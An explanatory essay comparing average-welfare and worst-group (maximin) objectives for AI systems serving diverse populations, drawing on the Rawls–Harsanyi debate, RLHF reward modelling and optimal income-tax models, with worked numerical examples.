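# When worst-group objectives are safe approximations of welfare objectives in AI systems serving diverse populations

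## What do average-welfare and worst-group objectives ask of an AI system?

An average-welfare objective scores an AI system by how well off it leaves people on average, while a worst-group objective counts only how well off it leaves the group it serves worst. The same system often scores highest on both, but not always.

The dispute over these objectives predates their use in AI. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society arranges its economic inequalities to benefit its least advantaged members. He defended this partly by appeal to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi replied that maximin is reasonable only where it gives nearly the same result as maximising expected utility, and that it gives unacceptable results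 where the two differ. He still accepted it as an "admissible approximation" in many practical cases. This raises the question of when AI developers whose goal is average welfare can safely aim at the welfare of the worst-off group instead.

### Policies, groups and the two objectives

A policy is a rule for what the system does in every situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the policy gives a probability to every possible reply. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. In the examples below, it runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as the person could want). A group's utility is the mean over its members and over the situations in which they use the system. A group's share is the fraction of the people served who belong to it.

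Write U₁(π), U₂(π) and so on for the groups' utilities under a policy π, and p₁, p₂ and so on for their shares, which add up to 1. Then:

Average welfare: W(π) = p₁U₁(π) + p₂U₂(π) + … + pₖUₖ(π)

Worst-group objective: M(π) = the smallest of U₁(π), U₂(π), …, Uₖ(π)

For a fixed population, raising W is the same as raising the total of everyone's utility, which is the utilitarian aim. M does not depend on the groups' shares of the population, so the worst-served group determines the score whether it has 2% or 60% of the users. Both formulas use group means, so M can miss a badly served individual inside a well-served group, and redrawing the groups can change which policy scores highest on M.

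M also leaves ties. Suppose one policy gives two groups 0.60 and 0.90, and another gives both 0.60. M ranks the two policies equally because the worst group gets 0.60 either way, although the first policy is better for one group and no worse for the other. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off groups, then the third-worst-off if those also tie, and so on. Harsanyi notes that Rawls preferred a version of this kind where the simpler rule was not specific enough.

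### Two groups, four policies

Suppose a city runs one assistant to answer questions about public services. Eighty percent of the assistant's users read the city's main language fluently, and 20% do not. Under Policy A, the assistant answers in precise official wording. Under Policy B, it uses plainer wording, which gives the fluent readers slightly less detail but helps the others a lot.

In a variant of this case, the minority speaks a language the assistant handles very badly. Policy C serves the majority well and the minority hardly at all. Policy D drops the assistant and gives everyone a short list of phone numbers in both languages.

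| Case | Policy | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average welfare | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Mild | B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.816 | 0.80 |
| Severe | C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Severe | D | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Average welfare favours A and C, while the worst-group objective favours B and D. The welfare loss is the average welfare of the policy that is best on average minus that of the policy that is best for the worst-off group. It can't be negative, because no policy has higher average welfare than the first. The loss is 0.84 − 0.816 = 0.024 in the mild case and 0.74 − 0.12 = 0.62 in the severe case.

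Among 100 users, moving from A to B takes 0.08 from each of the 80 in the majority and gives 0.20 to each of the 20 in the minority, so the majority loses 6.4 units in total and the minority gains 4. Moving from C to D takes 62.4 units from the majority to give the minority 0.4. Both moves score higher on the worst-group objective, which has no term for the better-off group's losses. Leximin does not change this, as there is no tie to break. Randomising does not help either, because if the assistant followed C half the time and D half the time, the minority would average 0.11, below the 0.12 it gets from D alone.

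Average welfare does depend on the groups' shares of the population. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies the same two objectives under the names "utilitarian" and "egalitarian", but its average gives every party equal weight regardless of size. With equal weights, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.81, so the mild conflict disappears. The severe conflict remains, since C scores 0.50 against 0.12. Here, average welfare always means an average over people, not over groups.

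### Expected utility and the original position

Average welfare closely resembles expected utility in the theory of individual choice, which is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Maximin also favors taking it, because the worst outcome is 5 with the umbrella and 0 without it.

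Suppose instead that carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2, and walking dry and unburdened 8. Leaving the umbrella behind now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4. Maximin still favours carrying it, because 4 is more than 2. The outcomes are in the same order as before, but the gaps in utility between them have changed.

Harsanyi turned this theory of prudence into a theory of morality. Suppose someone must choose between two social systems, with an equal chance of being any person in the one they choose. If they maximise expected utility, they will pick the system with the higher average utility. In the city's case, a person who did not know which kind of user they would be would have a 0.8 chance of belonging to the majority. Their expected utility under policy A would be 0.84, equal to the policy's average welfare.

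Rawls used a similar thought experiment and came to a different answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that people in his original position agree on the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but nothing about their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. Rawls thought they would refuse to gamble on equal chances, since they could never renegotiate the choice and everything else in their lives would depend on it. He thought they would instead choose two principles. The first guarantees equal basic liberties and takes priority in any conflict with the second, which requires fair equality of opportunity and then the difference principle.

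The difference principle holds that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Its scope is narrower than its reputation suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, it governs how a society's economic system distributes income, wealth, powers and positions, and "least advantaged" refers to the lowest income class. Rawls also eventually said that maximin alone could not justify it. A worst-group objective for a chatbot has little in common with the difference principle beyond its form. It concerns one product instead of an economy, utility instead of income and office, and whatever groups the developer has named instead of the lowest income class. Someone could therefore consistently accept Rawls's principle for a tax system and reject policy D.

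### How a language model comes to have one policy for everyone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's choices between possible answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model towards answers that score higher. RLHF once dominated the last phase of training, but it is now one of several methods used there, mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

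The second step needs some way to get from choices to scores. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one unit raises an option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two units raises it to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these chances, so choices can be used to estimate differences in utility but not its absolute level.

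The formula uses a single reward, r, for everyone. This is harmless if people broadly agree and their choices differ only through inattention or chance. But if they want different things, fitting one reward combines conflicting preferences into a collective one rather than measuring a shared one, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They show that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by an old voting rule, the Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

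A Borda score depends on how often people prefer an answer and only indirectly on how much they prefer it, so it matches neither objective. It tends to reward answers that are broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes two risks: averaging may dilute something that a large group strongly wants, or lose a rare preference that matters a great deal to the few who hold it. Ordinary RLHF therefore does not by itself maximise average welfare, and comparing W with M means comparing two objectives that standard training does not quite optimise.

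Zhong and colleagues give a small example of how pooling people's choices loses information. Half the population values three possible answers at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. When everyone's choices are pooled, each answer beats each other answer half the time, so a single reward model cannot identify the middle answer as the compromise. It may select one of the extremes by chance, which gives half the population 0. If the developer keeps the two sets of choices separate and learns a reward for each, the worst-group objective selects the compromise, which gives both halves 1/2.

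The average in this example is 1/2 whichever answer the model gives, so the worst-group objective protects both halves without lowering average welfare. A model that gave each extreme answer half the time would do equally well on both measures, because a group's utility is averaged over the model's answers. The case for attending to the worst-off group is about as strong here as it can be, even for a strict utilitarian.

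*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) defines the worst-group objective for a language model as maximizing the lowest expected reward across groups minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Knowing every group's reward does not remove the conflict, because a single model must still serve all of them.

The objectives conflict because of that last condition, which makes people who want different things share one policy. If the city could tell its users apart and give each group its own policy, it would use A for fluent readers and B for the rest. The groups would get 0.90 and 0.80, average welfare would rise to 0.88, and the worst group would do as well as it does under B. This arrangement would be best under both objectives. In the severe case, using C for the majority and D for the minority would give 0.90 and 0.12, and again the objectives would agree. People may have to share a policy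 because the system does not know who is asking, or because the decision applies to everyone, such as one moderation rule for a whole platform. In the second case, more information about users would not make separate policies possible.

### What "safe approximation" means

Harsanyi's condition for maximin was that the policies it recommends yield expected utility "as high, or almost as high" as the best available. He didn't quantify "almost", and the acceptable loss surely depends on what a unit of utility stands for. A loss of 0.024 matters little if it measures how pleasant people find a chatbot's tone, but it might matter in a system that allocates hospital beds.

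A worst-group objective is a safe approximation of average welfare if the welfare loss is small on average across the situations the system will encounter, weighted by how often each arises, and if no situation, however rare, produces a very large loss.

The second requirement is needed because an average can hide rare but severe losses. Suppose that 99% of the city's situations look like the mild case and 1% like the severe one. The mean welfare loss is 0.99 × 0.024 + 0.01 × 0.62, or about 0.03, which many developers would accept. Yet in the severe case the assistant loses most of its value to four-fifths of its users to improve things for the rest by 0.02. Harsanyi closed his paper by warning against serious commitment to any principle, however convenient, that is bound to produce utterly wrong policies from time to time. He had moral codes and ideologies in mind, but the warning also applies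 to software, which follows its objective even in the rare situations where the result is very bad. The second requirement is also harder to check. A developer can estimate the typical loss from records of use, but those records may not yet include the situations that would produce a very large one.

Both requirements take average welfare as the standard, which some people, including Rawls, do not accept. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds his argument for maximin uncompelling, but also concludes that the sum of utilities is only one of many functions that a correct morality might tell people to maximise. The choice of standard can reverse which case is more serious. For someone who cares only about the worst-off group, the mild case is more serious, because using average welfare makes that group lose 0.20 there, where A replaces B, and only 0.02 in the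 severe case, where C replaces D.

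## What did Harsanyi object to in maximin, and where did he allow it?

Harsanyi wrote his paper in May 1973 as a review of *A Theory of Justice*, and added a postscript after Rawls had answered some of his criticisms. The paper makes four claims about maximin, and a reader could accept some of them while rejecting others:

- Maximin gives reasonable advice only where it does about as well on expected utility as the best available option.
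- Where the two rules recommend policies with very different consequences, maximin is always the unreasonable one.
- Someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one.
- Maximin is acceptable as a practical approximation, although a basic moral principle has to be exactly right.

Arithmetic can settle most of the claim about probability. The claim that maximin is always at fault depends on moral judgements about cases, and the claim about approximation depends on how people and economies behave.

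### Two job offers

Harsanyi starts with a choice that affects only one person. Someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying there, with a very small chance that the plane will crash. The worst outcome is a poor job if the person stays and death if they go, so maximin recommends staying, however unlikely a crash is and however much the person wants the Chicago job.

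Expected utility takes the chance of a crash into account. Suppose that death has a utility of 0, the New York job 0.99 and the Chicago job 1. If p is the probability of a crash, the Chicago offer has an expected utility of 1 − p, which beats 0.99 whenever p is below 0.01. More generally, if D, N and C are the utilities of death, the New York job and the Chicago job, the person should fly when:

p < (C − N) / (C − D)

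A one-in-a-million risk easily meets this condition with the numbers above. If the person barely preferred the Chicago job, the risk might not meet it, and then expected utility would also favour New York.

Harsanyi adds that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He attributes this to a failure of continuity. Under a sensible rule, a bad outcome matters less as it becomes less likely, but under maximin it matters just as much when its probability is one in a billion as when it is one in two. By his account, maximin and related rules were the prevailing approach to choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until paradoxes like these led most decision theorists to favour expected utility.

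### The probability that maximin implies

Rawls objected to people in the original position using any probability that had no empirical support. He thought equal probabilities would be reasonable if they used probabilities at all.

Harsanyi replied that nobody who makes choices can avoid assigning probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose someone is offered a choice of two free bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and the other paying $100 if the candidate doesn't. Refusing both would be foolish. Picking the first amounts to giving the candidate at least a 50% chance, and picking the second at most 50%, even if the person never thinks of a number. Harsanyi also relied on a theorem of decision theory that anyone whose choices meet a few conditions of rationality acts as if they were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. One such condition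 is that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

If so, people who follow maximin also act on a probability, and the job example shows why Harsanyi put that probability at one or nearly one. Someone who maximises expected utility would stay in New York only if the crash probability p were at least (C − N)/(C − D). When the New York job is worth 0.99, this threshold is 1%. But maximin also recommends staying when the job is worth 0.01, hardly better than death, and the threshold is then 99%. Only someone almost certain of a crash would agree with maximin in every version of the example.

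In a single decision, the implied probability can be much lower. Suppose a person does not know which kind of user of the previous section's city assistant they will be, and gives probability w to belonging to the minority. In the mild case, policy A has an expected utility of 0.90 − 0.30w and policy B has 0.82 − 0.02w, so B is better once w exceeds about 0.29. The minority's real share is 0.20, so a person needs to be only modestly pessimistic to prefer B. In the severe case, w would have to exceed 0.975 for D to beat C. Harsanyi's description therefore fits the severe case well but exaggerates what maximin implies in the mild one.

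In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) tried to avoid this line of argument by distinguishing maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty from maximin as a criterion of fair distribution. He called them "two very different things" and set out to defend the criterion with reasons that do not depend on the rule. If those reasons hold up, the argument about implied probabilities does not affect them, but Harsanyi's remaining examples still do because they concern distribution directly.

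### Three choices between people

In the first example, a doctor has two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. Patient A is otherwise healthy. Patient B also has terminal cancer, and the drug would prolong B's life by several months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires giving the drug to B, who is worse off, but that by utilitarian and common-sense standards it should go to A, who would benefit far more.

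Which patient maximin favours in this example depends on what the utilities measure. Suppose they measure only future years of life, and that the drug would give A 40 years or B half a year. The untreated patient gets 0 either way, so maximin is indifferent, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of A. Now suppose the utilities cover whole lives, and that A's life so far has been worth 50 and B's, because of the cancer, only 48. Treating A produces lives worth 90 and 48, while treating B produces lives worth 50 and 48.5. Maximin now favours B, who gains half a unit, although A would have gained 40. Harsanyi's conclusion that maximin favours B depends on numbers like these. Developers face the same choice of measure. A group that a system serves well may still be the worst off in life, and a worst-group objective will then direct effort to different people depending on whether it measures how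 well the system serves them or how well their lives go overall.

The second example avoids this complication. Two people have all they need materially, and their society has a surplus that it can spend on only one of them. It could pay for person A, who has exceptional mathematical ability and an all-consuming interest in the subject, to study higher mathematics, or for person B, who has a severe intellectual disability, to receive remedial training. B might learn to tie their shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. Suppose studying mathematics would raise A's welfare from 0.60 to 0.90 and the training would raise B's from 0.20 to 0.21. B is worse off than A under either option, so maximin requires society to fund the training for a gain of 0.01 and forgo a gain of 0.30.

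In Harsanyi's third example, one member of a large society has a severe intellectual disability, and a new treatment would improve their condition very slightly. Society could pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members. The difference principle, as Harsanyi reads it, requires the treatment regardless of how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, had already raised a similar problem. Maximin would apparently require a society to adopt medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if paying for them reduced everyone else to poverty.

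According to Harsanyi, Rawls knew that his principle had such implications and thought them morally desirable. Rawls appealed to Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and never merely as means, which he took to forbid putting A's interests before B's just because A would benefit more. Harsanyi found this reading forced. He argued that using someone merely as a means normally involves exploiting their body or abilities for other people's benefit, and that B had no prior right to the resources. If denying B a small benefit did count as using B, then denying A a very large one would surely count as using A. Arrow made the related point that Rawls wants the talents of the more able to work for the benefit of the less able, which also looks like using some people as means.

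### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi illustrates his own version of the original position with a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor government official at best. This is a personal preference, but it would be a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems as though he were equally likely to end up in anyone's position in whichever one he chose.

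In a society of n people, each of those chances is 1/n, so his expected utility equals the society's average utility. Harsanyi published the argument in 1953 and 1955. Arrow notes that the economist William Vickrey had stated the idea in 1945, in a paper mostly about something else.

The algebra is undisputed, so the argument is only as strong as its assumptions. Harsanyi gives two grounds for the equal probabilities. One is the principle of indifference, under which people treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to think otherwise. The other is the moral ground that equal probabilities give every person's interests the same weight from the start. The moral ground does not depend on any view about ignorance, but it gives people a reason to reject the set-up if they doubt that gains should count equally whatever the position of the person who receives them.

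Rawls also worried about the utilities themselves. Economists estimate them from people's choices between gambles, following a method of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Rawls thought that a taste for gambling had no moral significance. Harsanyi answered that such choices show how much people want things. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 must value $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as $5. On this reading, the person gambles because they badly need a large sum and would hardly miss a small one, not because they are reckless. Arrow agreed with Harsanyi, because the utilities already reflect people's aversion to risk. Someone who maximises average utility can therefore be cautious to any degree, and maximin is the limiting case of extreme caution. But Arrow also noted that people have different utility functions, so even if everyone wanted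 to maximise a sum of utilities, they might not agree on which sum. In that case, he thought the assumption of equal probabilities was open to question.

Rawls also argued that someone in the original position could more easily justify a cautious choice to their descendants. Harsanyi thought a vote for maximin would be harder to justify, because every descendant except the worst-off person could complain that it had denied them a life-saving drug or a much-wanted education to give someone else a minor benefit.

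### Does maximin apply only to large institutions?

In his 1974 paper, Rawls answered the counterexamples by limiting the scope of maximin. He called it "a macro not a micro principle". He did not intend doctors to use it to decide how to treat patients, or universities to decide how to treat students.

Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" and said that every one of his examples could be made larger. The case of one doctor and two patients could become a country deciding whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, which would affect several hundred thousand people at a time. The country could also face a choice between several hundred thousand gifted students and the same number of people with severe intellectual disabilities who would gain little from more education. He asked whether Rawls really believed that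 different moral principles applied once a situation involved more than some number x of people, and what could possibly determine x.

Harsanyi's rejoinder defeats the idea that the number of people matters in itself, but it is less effective if Rawls was distinguishing kinds of decision. As Arrow points out, Rawls meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for each decision about who gets what. A national rule for rationing antibiotics affects many people, but it can still be seen as a decision about who gets what, made within institutions chosen on other grounds. This reading would save Rawls's theory from Harsanyi's examples only by placing health rationing outside its scope. A chatbot with a hundred million users would also fall outside it, because the chatbot serves many people but does not set the terms on which a society works. Rawls's reply therefore does not support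 using maximin for the chatbot.

Arrow agreed with Harsanyi that maximin would have unacceptable consequences if it really differed from maximising the sum of utilities, but he suggested that the practical differences were not great. Rawls had dismissed cases like the ruinous medical procedure because he assumed that real societies are "close-knit", meaning that as the prospects of the better-off rise, those of the worst-off keep rising too. Arrow thought this was false on its face, because a government can cut income tax for the rich and welfare payments at the same time. But part of his reason for thinking the differences small was that, if Rawls's assumption were true, maximin and maximising the sum of utilities would not differ in practice.

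Harsanyi accepted the conditional claim but thought Arrow was too optimistic about the facts. He agreed that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism would recommend much the same thing in most situations, but believed they differed greatly in some important ones, and he noted that Arrow seemed to admit as much in his own discussion. He and Arrow therefore disagreed about how common the exceptions are, though neither tried to count them.

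### A test on income tax

Harsanyi's only numerical example of the difference was about taxation. In it, a study based on maximin concludes that the highest income group should pay a marginal rate of 50%, meaning 50 pence of tax on each extra pound earned, because higher rates would discourage too much work. He said a utilitarian could infer that the right rate was certainly no more than 50% and presumably lower, "though perhaps not very much lower". He liked this use of maximin because it requires less detailed knowledge of people's utilities, and he suggested that economists might estimate how far the maximin rate exceeds the utilitarian one.

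Arrow explains that if people didn't react to taxes, maximin and utilitarianism would both lead to equal incomes, provided everyone has the same utility function and an extra pound means less to people the more they have. But as the tax on more productive people rises, they work less, and past some point the government collects less money to pass on to the poor. A government that follows maximin raises the tax to that point, while a utilitarian one normally stops earlier because it also counts what the taxpayers lose.

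In *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* (1976), the economist Stern computed both rates in a single model. Everyone in it has the same preferences but a different earning power. The government taxes all earnings at the same rate and pays everyone the same grant. The least productive person earns nothing and lives on the grant, so maximin means making the grant as large as possible. The results depend heavily on ε, which measures how readily people swap consumption for leisure. Stern estimated it at 0.4 from studies of how men's working hours respond to wages.

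| Responsiveness (ε) | No preference for equality | Moderate preference for equality | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 75% | 95% or more |
| 0.4 | 22% | 48% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 29% | 62% |

These rates are for a government that taxes only to redistribute. In the second column, an extra pound counts the same for two people with equal wages, even if one has a larger grant or other unearned income. In the third, it counts four times as much for a person with half the other's resources. It isn't obvious which column gives Harsanyi's utilitarian rate, because his utilities already include how quickly an extra pound loses its value to a person. Stern preferred the moderate version and described its results as utilitarian. At Stern's estimate of ε, the maximin rate is 36 or 62 percentage points higher, depending on the column, which is much more than "a little".

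Other models give smaller gaps. Mirrlees, in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, let the marginal rate vary with income. Stern reports that Mirrlees found utilitarian rates of 20% to 22% for the median person and said he had expected higher ones. Anthony Atkinson then applied maximin to the same model and got about 50%. Boskin and Sheshinski (1976), in *Optimal Income Redistribution When Individual Welfare Depends upon Relative Income*, used a model in which taxes discourage education instead of work. They found maximin rates of 35% to 47% and utilitarian rates of 27% to 37%, with a gap of 4 to 16 points between the two under the same assumptions.

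Boskin and Sheshinski also found an exception to the part of the inference that Harsanyi was certain of. They let people care about how their consumption compares with the average. When this concern was strong, the utilitarian tax rate was higher than the maximin rate, in one case 67% compared with 43%. A higher tax improves the relative position of everyone with a low income, and average welfare includes all of them, whereas maximin considers only the person at the bottom. But average consumption was lower under the utilitarian tax than under the maximin tax, by 12% in one case and 24% in another. Boskin and Sheshinski warned that there was almost no evidence that people care about relative income this much. Still, Harsanyi appealed to relative income elsewhere in his paper, when he argued that people gain less utility when everyone's income rises than when only their own does.

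#### The highest incomes

Harsanyi's guess was about the highest income group, but most of these figures are for everyone or for the median person. A short derivation, now standard in the economics of taxation, shows that his guess was better supported for the highest earners.

Let the top bracket begin at an income of s, and let the people in it earn z on average. Raising the tax rate t by a small amount d takes d(z − s) from each of them if they go on earning as before. They will in fact earn less. If e is the percentage by which their income falls when the share they keep falls by 1%, each one's income drops by e·z·d/(1 − t), and the government loses t times that amount. Finally, let g be the value of a pound to a top earner relative to the value of a pound to the government. At the best rate, a further small rise would do as much harm as good:

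(1 − g)(z − s) = e·z·t / (1 − t)

If we write a for z/(z − s), the best rate is:

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e)

Under maximin g is 0, since top earners are not the worst off, so a maximin rate of 50% means that a·e is 1. A utilitarian who thinks that a pound is worth a tenth as much to a top earner as to the government would set the rate at 0.9/1.9, or 47%. If it is worth a quarter as much, the rate is 43%, and if half as much, 33%. So the guess is about right for very rich people, because an extra pound means so little to them that a utilitarian gives their losses almost no weight, and maximin gives them none. The objectives differ more at lower incomes, where a utilitarian cares about people to whom maximin still gives no weight. The derivation assumes that people react only to the marginal rate and do not care about each other's incomes.

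#### From tax rates to welfare

Two very different tax rates can produce similar welfare, and Harsanyi's test is whether expected utility is almost as high under maximin. Stern's tables allow that comparison because they measure each outcome by the amount of consumption that would be equally good if everyone received it and nobody worked. His central case assumes an ε of 0.4, a moderate preference for equality, and a government that also needs about a fifth of output for its own spending. The best tax rate is then 54%, and the outcome is worth 0.174. The maximin rate is 87%. Stern gives values of 0.165 for a rate of 80% and 0.150 for a rate of 90%, so the maximin outcome is worth roughly 0.156.

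The welfare loss is therefore about 10%, which is more than the loss from abolishing redistribution. If the government taxed people at 18%, just enough to pay for its own spending, and gave no grants, the outcome would be worth 0.167. Someone with Stern's moderate preference for equality would rather have that than the maximin tax. Yet the maximin tax raises the worst-off person's grant from 0.089 to 0.139. This is a serious conflict over a large benefit, unlike the conflicts over shoelaces and a few months of life.

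The loss is very small when people hardly respond to taxes. With ε at 0.1, the best rate is 79% and gives an outcome worth 0.227, while a rate of 90% gives 0.225. Stern proves that if people do not substitute between consumption and leisure at all, the best rate is 100% whatever the preference for equality. Everyone then ends up equally well off at the highest average the tax system can reach, so maximin gives the same rate. Arrow had called the practical implications of the first maximin tax studies "as yet dubious" because economists knew too little about incentives. For the same reason, it is hard to say in advance how good an approximation maximin is, since that depends on how strongly people respond to taxes.

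### How much rests on shared intuitions?

Rawls had warned that a counterexample may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, when the important question is how often and how far it is wrong. Harsanyi replied that this could excuse errors in minor details but not in a theory's most basic principle. He conceded that his examples described rather special situations, but still concluded that maximin is always the unreasonable rule when it conflicts with expected-utility maximization. He based "always" on a handful of cases and the expectation that readers would react to them as he did.

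The job-offer example probably commands the widest agreement, but in it the person who risks dying in the crash is also the one who would enjoy the job in Chicago. In the other examples, one person bears the loss and another gets the benefit. Treating the two kinds of case alike requires accepting that a moral choice is like a gamble over whose life one will lead. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that this is the real disagreement between the two men. In his account, Rawls's original position expresses ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses an ideal of impersonality, and whether people in the original position may use probabilities is a question of political philosophy. If Moehler is right, Rawls did not make a mistake in decision theory, and the paradoxes of maximin as a rule for individual choice are not enough to refute him.

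Harsanyi's examples that involve several people all set a trivial gain for the worst-off person against an enormous loss for someone else. In the two-student example above, A stands to gain 30 times as much as B. A rule that counted each unit of B's utility as worth five units of A's, or even 29, would also fund A's mathematics. The example is therefore good evidence against giving the worst-off person absolute priority, but it doesn't show that they should get no priority. Harsanyi compares maximin with average utility as if they were the only candidates.

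Turning the proportions around produces a case that he does not discuss. Suppose that a change to some service would give 99 people 0.01 more utility each and take 0.90 from the one person who was already worst off. The total rises by 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, so average welfare favours the change and maximin opposes it. Many people who agree with Harsanyi about the antibiotic would, I suspect,

 side with maximin here. A utilitarian can answer that people find it hard to appreciate many small gains added together. That may be true, but it means setting common sense aside in this case after relying on it in the others.

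Harsanyi also says in the paper that both theories seem to go wrong on how much each generation should save for later ones. The difference principle requires no net saving, because technical progress will make later generations richer anyway. The standard utilitarian calculation, published by Frank Ramsey in 1928, can require a society to save well over half its income, which Harsanyi calls clearly unacceptable. Rawls avoided his own theory's answer by assuming that people in the original position care about their descendants, an assumption Harsanyi dismissed as ad hoc.

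Harsanyi defended utilitarianism by revising the utilities. He argued that investments may lose their value, as canals did when the railways came, that extra income brings no extra status when everyone gets it, and that inherited wealth can weaken people's motivation. These are sensible points about what makes people better off, but he looked for them because utilitarianism with the original utilities led to a conclusion he could not accept. A defender of maximin could revise the description of who is worst off, and by how much, in the same way. If either side can adjust the utilities after seeing what its rule recommends, those recommendations are much weaker evidence that one rule is always right.

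## How do defenders of priority for the worst off reply?

Rawls compared people's shares of primary goods rather than their utilities, so he did not have to take a side in the argument over how to revise utilities. Primary goods, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, are useful to almost anyone, whatever they want from life.

This choice takes some of Harsanyi's examples outside the difference principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's "least advantaged" are people, such as unskilled workers, who do their share of society's work and get the least for it. Separate principles of assistance, which he left unspecified, cover people whose disabilities permanently prevent them from working. The difference principle therefore does not require a society to fund remedial training instead of a mathematician's education,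 but it avoids this by leaving out some of the people with the strongest claim to be worst off. A developer who measures utility and counts every user cannot make the same reply.

Because basic liberties come first in Rawls's theory, a society also cannot restrict anyone's freedom of religion in order to raise the lowest incomes.

### When is maximin a reasonable rule?

Rawls agreed with Harsanyi that maximin is usually a poor guide to choice under uncertainty. He thought it was reasonable when a choice has three features:

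- The person choosing has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- The maximin option guarantees a result they can live with, and they care little about gains above it.
- Every other option could lead to a result they could not accept.

Rawls believed that the choice between his principles and utilitarianism in the original position has all three. People there choose once, for life. If they chose a utilitarian principle, they might turn out to belong to a religious minority whose freedom society restricts to raise total welfare. Rawls thought that anyone who would risk this for other benefits did not take their convictions seriously. The argument does not assume a general dislike of risk, because even people who like to gamble have reason to avoid a repressive society that would leave them little room to do so.

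Rawls later said that the lack of probabilities played only a minor role. This weakens Harsanyi's criticism, much of which concerned Rawls's refusal to use probabilities. If the other two features are enough, people could know their chances of occupying each social position and still reject utilitarianism.

Neither of the city assistant's cases has all three features. In both cases, the city knows that 20% of users are in the minority. In the mild case, policy A gives that minority 0.60, which is tolerable. In the severe case, policy D guarantees everyone only 0.12, which is too low to be acceptable.

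Where people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, Harsanyi could accept maximin too. Suppose the maximin policy gives everyone at least 0.80, and no available policy gives anyone more than 0.85. Average welfare is at least 0.80 under maximin and at most 0.85 under any other policy, so maximin loses at most 0.05. If utilities measure how much people care about their gains, Rawls's premise that they care little about gains above the minimum is enough to make maximin a good approximation.

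The same three features explain why maximin cannot justify the difference principle by itself. Rawls considered a rival, restricted utility, which protects basic liberties and fair opportunities, guarantees a minimum income, and then maximises average utility, much as a welfare floor would. Because even the worst position in such a society would be acceptable, the alternative to the difference principle is no longer intolerable. Rawls conceded that such views were much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism.

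### What could the worst off accept?

Rawls relied on arguments about fair distribution to defend the difference principle against restricted utility. These arguments support what he called the maximin equity criterion, which is distinct from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty.

One reply is about reciprocity. If a society with two classes starts from equal incomes and allows more and more inequality, both classes gain at first, because higher rewards encourage people to produce more. At some point the lower class has as much as it can get, and any further gain for the upper class comes at the lower class's expense. The difference principle allows inequality only up to that point. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, show that, with two classes, this is also the most equal arrangement among those in which nobody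 can gain without someone else losing.

Rawls and Arrow suggested that utilitarianism and priority for the worst off would agree in practice if the fortunes of different classes were closely linked. Shenoy and Martin correct them by pointing out that the links may hold only up to the point where the lower class does best. A utilitarian would go past that point if the upper class gained more than the lower class lost, while someone who gives priority to the worst off would not.

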